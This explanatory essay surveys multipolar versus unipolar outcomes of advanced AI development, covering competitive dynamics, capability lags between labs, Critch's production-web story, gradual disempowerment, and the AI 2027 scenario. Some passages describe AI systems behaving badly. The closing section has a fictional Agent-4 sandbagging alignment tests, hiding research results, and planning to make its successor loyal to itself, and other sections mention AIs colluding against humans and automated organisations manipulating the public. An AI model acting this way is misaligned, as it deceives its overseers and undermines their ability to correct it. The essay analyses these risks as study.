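# Multipolar outcomes of advanced AI development and the role of governance institutions

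## What a multipolar transition to advanced AI is

A multipolar transition to advanced AI is one in which several actors, which may be companies, states or AI systems, hold comparable power and none can impose its will on the rest. In a unipolar outcome, one of them gains lasting control over the others. "Advanced AI" in this context usually means AI that could do most of the work on which economic and military power depends, including the research that produces better AI.

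The distinction became common through *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the top a singleton. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or an AI that had taken control. He contrasts singletons with multipolar scenarios. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Raemon and Dakara, describes these simply as futures in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Bostrom also allowed that a multipolar world might not last, since one competitor could later pull ahead or the competitors could unite by treaty. Arguments about the transition therefore don't necessarily apply to the world that follows.

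Polarity is also a matter of degree. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a range from a single superintelligent system under one global authority to a loose network of people, AI agents and mixed organisations that cooperate under shared rules. A world with three or four nationalised AI projects would fall between the two.

### Companies, states and AI systems

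"Several actors" can mean several companies, several states or several AI systems acting on their own, and the three counts can come apart.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard with one another, but all three are American. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes how the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic switched off access for everyone. A customer in Berlin could still choose among several American developers that week, but all of them answered to the US government.

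Among states, by contrast, the main rivals are the United States and China. If each government merged its country's AI companies into a single national project, the market would disappear, but the world would still have two poles.

AI systems are the hardest to count. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider only these, calling a scenario unipolar if one artificial superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. One company might run thousands of agents that end up pursuing different aims, or agents run by two rival companies might collude, and breaking up a monopoly would not prevent either.

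### Which outcome is worse

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has about a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If fifty survive, about five will share humanity's values, and the chance that none will is about half a percent (0.9 to the fiftieth power). Humans could then have some influence as members of a coalition, much as small states do in alliances.

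That arithmetic assumes the fifty draws are independent, and they may well not be. Developers train their models by similar methods on similar data, so a flaw in those methods could appear in all fifty, which would then be no safer than the single AI. Five friendly systems would also help little if the other forty-five made a deal without them. Thane Ruthenis argues, in one of the essays that Raemon and Dakara list, that AIs at odds with one another might still ally against humans.

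Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry more about war. Superintelligences that fought one another indefinitely could destroy humanity even if humans took no part. They call their preference for multipolarity tentative, and concede that if lasting conflict is likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be better.

Critics of a multipolar world raise three concerns besides war. The first is a race in which each actor gains by moving faster and accepting less safety, though all would be better off if all were careful. The second is proliferation, because the more actors hold powerful AI, the more of them can build a biological weapon or mount a crippling cyberattack. The third is that competition can erode human control even without an attack. A firm that keeps a person involved in every decision loses business to a firm that doesn't, so people may hand over one decision after another without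 ever having chosen the overall result.

One objection to a unipolar world is the risk of tyranny, including the possibility that a small group uses AI to seize power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds several others. The winner could fix one set of values permanently. The winning organisation's top post would attract ruthless people, fewer outsiders would probe its AI for deception, and the organisation would be a single point of failure. The essay also associates unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide. This argument is weaker, because nobody has yet governed the whole world and the historical examples must therefore come from states that had rivals.

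Its point about pre-emptive attack seems to me the most important of these, because the danger would come before anyone had won. A state that expects a rival's project to gain permanent control has a reason to strike while it still can. Those who favour unipolarity because they think it would be safe also have to consider the risks of reaching it.

Scenario writers have found good and bad versions of both centralised and decentralised AI development. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or spread out, and gives each scenario two endings. In the Plateau scenario, many developers share a slowing technology. In one ending, everyone has cheap AI tools by 2029. In the other, progress resumes and a company releases a strong model for anyone to download. Outsiders strip out its safeguards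 within months, a wave of automated hacking follows, and no one can recall the model. The number of developers is much the same in both endings, and the outcome depends mostly on how capable the freely available model is and whether governments and firms have prepared for it.

### What decides between them

A natural first thought is that the front-runner will use its lead to stop everyone else, if the lead is long enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this into a small model with two AIs. Each needs a takeoff time T, the period from its first existence until it can act effectively in the world. The second starts later than the first by a lag L. After takeoff, the leader needs a time A to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and the follower needs a time D to prepare a defence. The attack is ready at T + A, the defence at L + T + D. T cancels,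 and the outcome is unipolar whenever

A < L + D.

The condition favours the leader. A follower that works as fast as its attacker still loses because it started later. If the lag alone is longer than the attack takes, even an instant defence comes too late. In the paper's illustrative example, the lag is months, while attack and defence take days. Assigning probabilities to the possible orderings of these three times gives a unipolar outcome a probability of at least 92 percent. The inputs are made up, so the figure shows how the model behaves and is not a forecast.

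Several simplifications push towards that result: an attack on an undefended rival always works, there is only one round, and the two sides cannot bargain. Nuclear powers have sometimes fought one another, as India and Pakistan did in 1999, but never with nuclear weapons, which is some reason to doubt that rivals cannot bargain. Both AIs are also assumed to have the same takeoff time, which is why T drops out. If the leader's AI can speed up its own development, T no longer cancels, because the follower is then behind by its late start plus whatever the leader has gained since.

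So the main question is how fast a lead grows once AI does AI research. Today a company's lead in AI gives it better products. If AI did the research, it would also give the company a lead in making the next AI, and a gap of a few months could widen by itself. But anything that lets followers copy the leader shortens L.

### How close the competitors are

By most measures, the field is crowded. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

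The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times". Often it passed between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, for example, led one after another from June 2025. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of lead, even one well inside the margin of error. But the leading companies' scores are still close. In the data for June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with an uncertainty range of more than ten points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 154.6.

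If a developer with a seven-week lead holds back a finished model for two months of extra safety testing, a rival may well overtake it before release. The pressure to avoid this turns ordinary competition into a race.

The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. By number of companies, China therefore looks more multipolar than the United States, although every model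 at the top of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. Estimates of how far these models trail the frontier range from four to ten months, partly because they rely on different tests. Hindustan Times reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the Chinese lag nearly twice as long on tests with secret questions as on tests with published ones, apparently because developers train towards the published kind, perhaps unintentionally. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and cyber defence. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models,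 measured the length of task that a model can complete and found a lag of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The latest estimate, from late November 2026, appears in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the frontier, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by a stricter test) |
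| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Hindustan Times, on Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, before June 2026 | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Open and closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 |
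| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, November 2026 | up to 9 |

The four-month figure probably understates the follower's lag, because Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it does better in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the scores. The average difference in score was eight points. Epoch AI calculates elsewhere that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so eight points is nearly seven months of progress. The lag is probably closer to seven or eight months than to four.

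It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence saw the gap on the LiveBench benchmark fall from 15 percent early in 2026 to 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime in a way that disadvantaged Chinese models, so part of that 18-point gap comes from the new tests.

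### What favours concentration

Computing power is expensive, which favours companies that already have a lot of it, but followers need much less of it than the leader. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels this figure speculative. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached almost the same score eight months later with about a seventh of that. If those figures are roughly right, a company without the largest data centres can still compete if it accepts being several months behind.

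Using a strong model takes hardware too. Kimi K3 is open to anyone, but its parameters fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Open weights therefore spread power mainly among organisations that own or can rent a lot of computing power. Revenue is even more concentrated. Tom's Hardware notes that eight of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, but closed providers had taken 96 percent of model revenue there in mid-2025. These figures are from different dates, but the revenue share matters because revenue pays for the next generation of models.

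Governments can tighten the constraint. The US Commerce Department restricted how Asian data centres rent advanced chips to Chinese customers, and Z.ai has delayed releases because it lacks chips, according to Tom's Hardware. American developers have also made it harder to distil their models, which means training another model on their outputs. In September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it. If the agencies are right, distillation has helped keep the field multipolar, and preventing it would leave Chinese developers further behind American ones.

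Automated AI research could matter more than any of this. Centre for Future Generations warns that it might compress years of progress into months. If a follower always stays four months behind and progress is 14 index points a year, the gap is a little under five points. If automated research tripled the pace, the same four-month lag would be a gap of 14 points, about the distance between GPT-4o of November 2024 and o1 of the month after. The follower would then be much weaker relative to the leader. More capable systems would also need less time to attack, but the lag in the inequality above might not shrink with it.

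There are reasons to doubt that one company would gain a decisive lead. Epoch's measure of frontier AI capabilities has risen fairly steadily since September 2024, with no sign yet of the acceleration that compounding research ought to produce. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their own models speed up their research, so the method isn't exclusive to the leader. If all developers accelerate equally, their ranking stays the same and only the gaps between them grow.

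All of these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies also use models internally before the public knows they exist, a practice known as internal deployment, and Epoch AI cautions that leading developers do not always release their most capable systems. A lead that was beginning to compound would appear first in these internal models. How soon outsiders noticed it would depend on the disclosure lag, the time between an event or new capability inside a company and outsiders learning of it.

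### Transparency, regulation and oversight

Proposals for governing this competition rely on transparency, regulation and oversight, which people often confuse. Transparency changes what others know. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window, for example, lets customers judge the kitchen before they sit down, though the cook may change nothing. Regulation changes what is permitted. A food code forbids leaving raw chicken out overnight, whether or not any customer has read it. Oversight changes who can intervene, such as an inspector who can enter the kitchen and close it immediately.

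CAISI's private test of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example of transparency in AI. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5, which is eight months older. The test seems to have corrected a developer's account of its own model, though The Decoder points out that CAISI belongs to a rival government and probably has a political agenda. An outside check is more credible when the body doing it has no stake in the result.

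The chip rental rules are regulation, since they limit what data centres may do without anyone having to learn what Z.ai is building. Oversight of the AI systems themselves is the least developed of the three. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention systems that could detect and disable a dangerous AI as an alternative to managing polarity, but leave open whether such systems are feasible.

Each of these can fail if another is missing. A limit on automated research would have little effect if no outsider could see how a company uses its models internally, and an inspector who could see everything but had no power to intervene could only observe. The same four questions therefore apply to every case below: who competes, what they hide and from whom, who can see it, and who can act. The last two are separate because the people who can see a problem are often not the people who can act on it. For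 example, a developer's own engineers may spot a danger months before any government does but have no authority to halt the work.

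## The production web, a story of automated companies with no one in charge

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes in detail how competition alone could erode human control. Critch tells several short stories in which ordinary commerce gradually leads to human extinction, and he calls the network of automated companies in them the production web.

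### How the companies drift away

In the first version of the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival software firms use it to build management assistants. The assistants read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers decide more slowly and lose business, so nearly every industry automates its management, in some cases up to the chief executive.

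Automated companies can close deals with one another faster than with anyone else. Those in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, form a small economy of their own. One company develops an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the staff, who leave with generous payouts. By then the network can run without any outside input.

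Few people object, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they now pay one another in digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the payments. Board members can't tell whether their own company is serving people or merely appeasing them. A court would want evidence that consumers are worse off, but consumers are getting more for less. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they make is for people. Production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

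Little of this depends on secrecy. In another version of the story, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too or fall behind. When citizens ask for a shutdown, officials see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Even accurate reports would not help at that point, because the governments can no longer act on what they learn.

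The fastest version takes little more than a year. It centres on decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make deals and hold money under their own contracts. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They build free houses, and when house prices fall they give homeowners cars and yachts to head off demands for regulation. In the second year they cover the Earth's surface with factories that build more factories. This version relies less on drift than the others and is close to a conventional AI takeover, since the programs also run news sites that manipulate the public and send armed drones to visit heads of state.

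### An outcome that survives a change of cast

In one variant, companies automate engineering before management, and the story ends the same way. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever actor carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front can swap places with those at the back without changing the destination.

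In the production web, competition keeps companies automating. A company that refuses to automate loses customers to one that does, and the money those customers spend pays for further automation. Persuading one company to abstain therefore achieves little, because another takes its place. Critch points out that talking a whole group of friends out of going to a restaurant can be easier than keeping one of them away. He likewise recommends reducing competitive pressure across an industry as well as making each AI system safe.

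He applies the idea to war too. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks and retaliates automatically, and one system malfunctions. Putting people in charge of the launch doesn't help if their public orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In both cases, the cause is that each country deters threats by making threats of its own.

A reader of the post objected that Critch assumes companies nearly always make the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. If the reader is right, a company that doesn't automate has more time before competition hurts it, and governments have more time to respond.

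### Would a company starve its own shareholders?

The most important objection came from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. He asked in the comments why a company whose AI served its shareholders would use its resources against them. Such a company would automate fully, join the network, produce as efficiently as its rivals and then hand the proceeds to its owners. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for them as other AIs worked to secure electricity for factories.

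Christiano argued that competition selects for companies that produce a lot but doesn't determine what their owners do with the proceeds. Companies would stop serving human needs entirely only if someone had handed control to a system that values production for its own sake. That would be a failure to align a single AI with the people it works for, and the solution would be better alignment.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can weaken it. He imagined an automated chief executive that always follows its board's instructions and at first meets with the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without meeting. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this. Other companies' boards do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they don't reach an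 agreement, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

Christiano did not accept that such an AI was aligned. He wrote that keeping owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He estimated that if one person saves 95 percent of their income while everyone else saves 99 percent, that person's share of the world falls by only about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. Critch agreed that the cost is small in the long run, but he worried that in the early years organisations that care only about power might overtake the rest before anyone had negotiated limits.

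Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world economy's roughly $130 trillion, and China produced another $14 trillion. He argued that this left few enough major powers for them to negotiate with one another, and that honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. Critch still put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10 percent or more, against about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power. In a 2024 essay he gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. The 10 and 50 percent estimates use different definitions, and both are personal judgements.

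Critch's argument holds only if human checks stay too expensive for a careful company to afford, and if boards and governments fail to reach an agreement that would protect them all. Christiano's argument depends on AI that keeps serving its owners for years without being checked. If developers can build such AI, Critch's ending is hard to explain, because at least some companies would provide for their owners. But Christiano's argument covers only shareholders, since even a company that serves them perfectly gives nothing to someone who owns no shares and can no longer earn a wage.

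### Why institutions respond to people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends that problem beyond companies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these systems need people to run. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern economy without human workers.

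In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of output. Most people can buy coffee because someone pays for their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and companies have less reason to produce what former workers need. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but lose their say in how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

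States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government can't mistreat its population too badly if the police come from that population and may refuse orders. AI could replace both the tax revenue and the police. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate relative disempowerment, in which a government can provide for its citizens and still give them little say.

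Culture has needed people to pass it on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. An idea that AI systems spread among themselves could outlast the people it harmed. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage. It spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

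Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, just as AI gave it better tools for surveillance. They add that companies that profit from automation would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, so people's loss of influence in one area makes a loss in the others more likely.

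This argument assumes less than Critch's story does, because it doesn't require any AI to disobey its immediate user or anyone to die. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), went through peer review at a leading machine learning conference.

### Who would actually lose power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would end up losing power. If people stop earning wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who by default are human. If AIs earn wages too, competition among systems that anyone can copy would probably keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. People with money would also still choose which films and ideas to pay for.

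In notes he calls very rough, Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would lose control. They are few enough to negotiate, and if alignment works, their AIs will warn them in time. He expects power to concentrate among a small group of people, and guesses that aligned AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good for people, and that a slow process leaves time to respond.

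Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that someone can hold formal power without real power. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the name of His Majesty, who once had a large say in them and now has almost none. Property rights hold only while a state enforces them, and culture shapes what people want to buy. He also thought that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them, so an AI loyal to an institution might not be loyal to whoever is nominally in charge.

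The example of the king is weaker than it looks because, as another commenter pointed out, English kings did not lose power unnoticed. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II was deposed. That history looks more like open struggle than gradual drift, although later monarchs gave up much of their remaining power peacefully.

Davidson also made the best case he could for the opposing view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds more adapting their models for particular customers. In this scenario, AI that flatters its users and lets them hand over more control sells better. People come to believe whatever justifies using it, for instance that the distant future doesn't matter. Those who insist on truthful AI do less business and become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. But the scenario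 requires AI that is somewhat misaligned, and many more competitors than the handful of companies and two main states near the frontier today.

Part of the disagreement is about what better advice would do. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* described the crux as whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Skilled AI diplomats might end an arms race or make ever more elaborate threats to win it, and nobody has much evidence either way.

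Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of this kind contain many feedback loops that make things worse and none that hold them back. People in them slide towards catastrophe without strikes, protests or political movements, which would be unusual for a change this large. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which makes a smooth decline less likely. People might still lose the conflict, and their chances would be worse once AI had replaced the workers who might strike and the police who might refuse to stop them.

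Several other papers in 2026 extended the original argument. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It relies on the claim, which researchers still dispute, that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush from one visible crisis to the next and neglect slower losses of influence. The paper doesn't show that this happens, but if it did, it would help explain why a gradual process might not get the timely response that Davidson expects.

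### Ten firms and the price of human review

A small example shows how much depends on the cost of being careful. Ten firms start at the same size. Nine let AI make their decisions and grow by 20 percent a year. The tenth has people review every major decision, which leaves it 10 percent smaller at the end of each year than it would otherwise have been. It therefore grows by 8 percent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). After ten years, its size relative to each rival is

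0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The careful firm has more than doubled in size, but its rivals have grown sixfold, so its share of the industry has fallen from 10 percent to 3.7 percent.

In the example, the careful firm falls to half its rivals' size in less than seven years. If review only slowed growth from 20 to 18 percent, the firm would still be 85 percent of a rival's size after ten years. Christiano's saver loses half their share only after ten-thousandfold growth, which would take about fifty years at 20 percent a year. The example also counts only the cost of review, though a reviewer who catches expensive mistakes would recover part of that cost.

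Now suppose a law requires all ten firms to keep human review. They all grow by 8 percent, the careful firm keeps pace with the others, and no board can gain an advantage by dropping review unless it breaks the law. Critch's boards wanted this bargain but couldn't reach it. After ten years, however, the industry is 63 percent smaller than it would have been without the law, and this lost growth gives every firm a reason to look for loopholes.

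A firm can still gain by moving to a country without the law. If one moves and grows by 20 percent a year again, after ten years it is nearly three times the size of each firm that stayed and has about a quarter of the industry. The other nine face the same choice the careful firm faced at the start, and their government is under pressure to relax the law. Applying the law to everything sold in the country, wherever the seller is based, would reduce the advantage of moving. But that works only while the firms need the country's customers, and companies in a production web trade mainly with one another.

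### What could interrupt the process

A duty on a whole industry directly addresses the problem that one careful firm can't solve. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a version of it in which firms automate too much for their own good. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts all firms. With a tax τ on each automated task, each of N firms automates a share of its tasks equal to

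α = (s − τ − ℓ/N) / k.

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the demand that all firms together lose, and k reflects how quickly further automation becomes more expensive. With ten firms, each counts only a tenth of the lost demand. Firms acting together would count all of it and choose (s − ℓ)/k. A tax of nine-tenths of ℓ would lead firms acting separately to the same choice. Rivals can't easily check one another's figures, but a tax authority can demand payroll records and audit purchases.

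The tax corrects only the harm that firms do to one another. As AI gets cheaper, s rises, and even firms acting together would automate more. If the government returns the revenue to the firms, displaced workers get nothing. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI use before they stop depending on their citizens, because they would have less reason to do so afterwards. Existing disclosure and audit laws for AI mainly cover the developers of powerful models, but most companies in a production web would only be their customers.

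Governments could also reserve certain decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would evade them and countries that refused to join would gain economically. People can also have the right to decide without having much influence. In Critch's story, board members keep their seats throughout, and officers launch missiles because a machine has told them to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a right to refuse an AI's recommendation matters little unless the organisation could still function after a refusal. Keeping trained staff and a working alternative for that purpose costs money every year.

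Governments would also need to measure how much influence people still have, and GDP would not be enough because it could rise even as that influence shrank. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much widely consumed media comes from people. They also suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand it. None of these measures has an obvious danger level, and a rising AI share could mean that people are getting more done or that they are losing control.

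Researchers have begun to study disempowerment in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines it in people's real conversations with language models and connects it with the larger scenario: if teams of people and AI produce work that no longer reflects human values but outcompete people working alone, such work could come to dominate the economy and culture. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a formal index as what a person could have achieved without an AI adviser minus what they can expect to achieve with one, both judged by the goals they had at the start. A positive result means that the advice has left them worse off. The index doesn't model advice that changes the person's goals, which is what *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts for culture. Someone whose AI had persuaded them to stop wanting any influence might still report being satisfied.

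## AI 2027, a scenario of two secret projects

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster loss of control than Critch's scenario, in which companies drift away from people over years and in full view. It begins inside one company, where only a few hundred people know what is happening. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's forecast as a story. The team started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw out many drafts. They first finished an ending in which the race continues, then wrote a more hopeful one that branches off from the same point.

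AI 2027 calls its fictional leading company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, becomes the centre of a national project in 2026, when Beijing starts merging China's best AI researchers into one group at a guarded site beside a nuclear power plant.

### What OpenBrain keeps to itself

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary research on algorithms that the company completes in one week with AI's help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and rises to 3 in January 2027 with a model named Agent-2, to 4 in March with Agent-3 and to about 50 in September with Agent-4.

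As the multiplier rises, the same disclosure lag hides more progress. If outsiders learn about a new model a month late, they are about six weeks of ordinary research behind at a multiplier of 1.5, and more than four years behind at 50. The real gap would be smaller, because better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and AI 2027 predicts diminishing returns. Even so, a delay that hardly matters in 2026 could leave outsiders unaware of a very different kind of system by late 2027.

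OpenBrain's secrecy starts when its safety team concludes that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection, though nobody knows whether it would try. The company decides not to release the model but keeps using it for research. AI safety researchers had long warned that such internal deployment could leave outsiders unable to keep up with what AI can do, but OpenBrain treats the danger from Agent-2 as a reason to tell the public less.

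In the scenario, about 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Of the staff, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 work on alignment. Congress, allied governments and the public don't know about Agent-2's capabilities. The secrecy keeps out almost everyone except China, the rival OpenBrain most wants to exclude, which steals Agent-2's trained parameters in February 2027.

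The White House responds by launching cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and by tightening security at OpenBrain. From May, anyone who works on the company's models needs a security clearance. Managers sideline or fire some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. One remaining spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing until August. OpenBrain had also promised to share models with the British government's AI testing institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company. It has no plans to release Agent-3, so it does not share the model with the institute.

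In July, the other American developers notice that they can no longer compete and ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side. OpenBrain releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, after giving outside evaluators one week to test it. One evaluator finds that, with some extra training, the model gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions for making a biological weapon.

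### The leak and the committee

Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies and achieves about a year of algorithmic progress every week. It also handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

Two findings point to Agent-4's misalignment. Agent-3, which tests Agent-4's alignment, finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if they had been trying to do the tasks badly. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to, though the probes sometimes produce false alarms. The alignment team circulates a memo and asks to go back to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months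 behind.

In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas. European governments hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. It then amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

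The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they consider extreme and unlikely. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, suggests more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

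The committee doesn't know whether Agent-4 is misaligned, which is the main question before it. It also doesn't know that Agent-4 has made great progress in understanding how AI models work internally and is hiding the results. And it underestimates how much China would concede for a deal. China approached American diplomats about arms control in August and got nowhere. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions the month after the vote.

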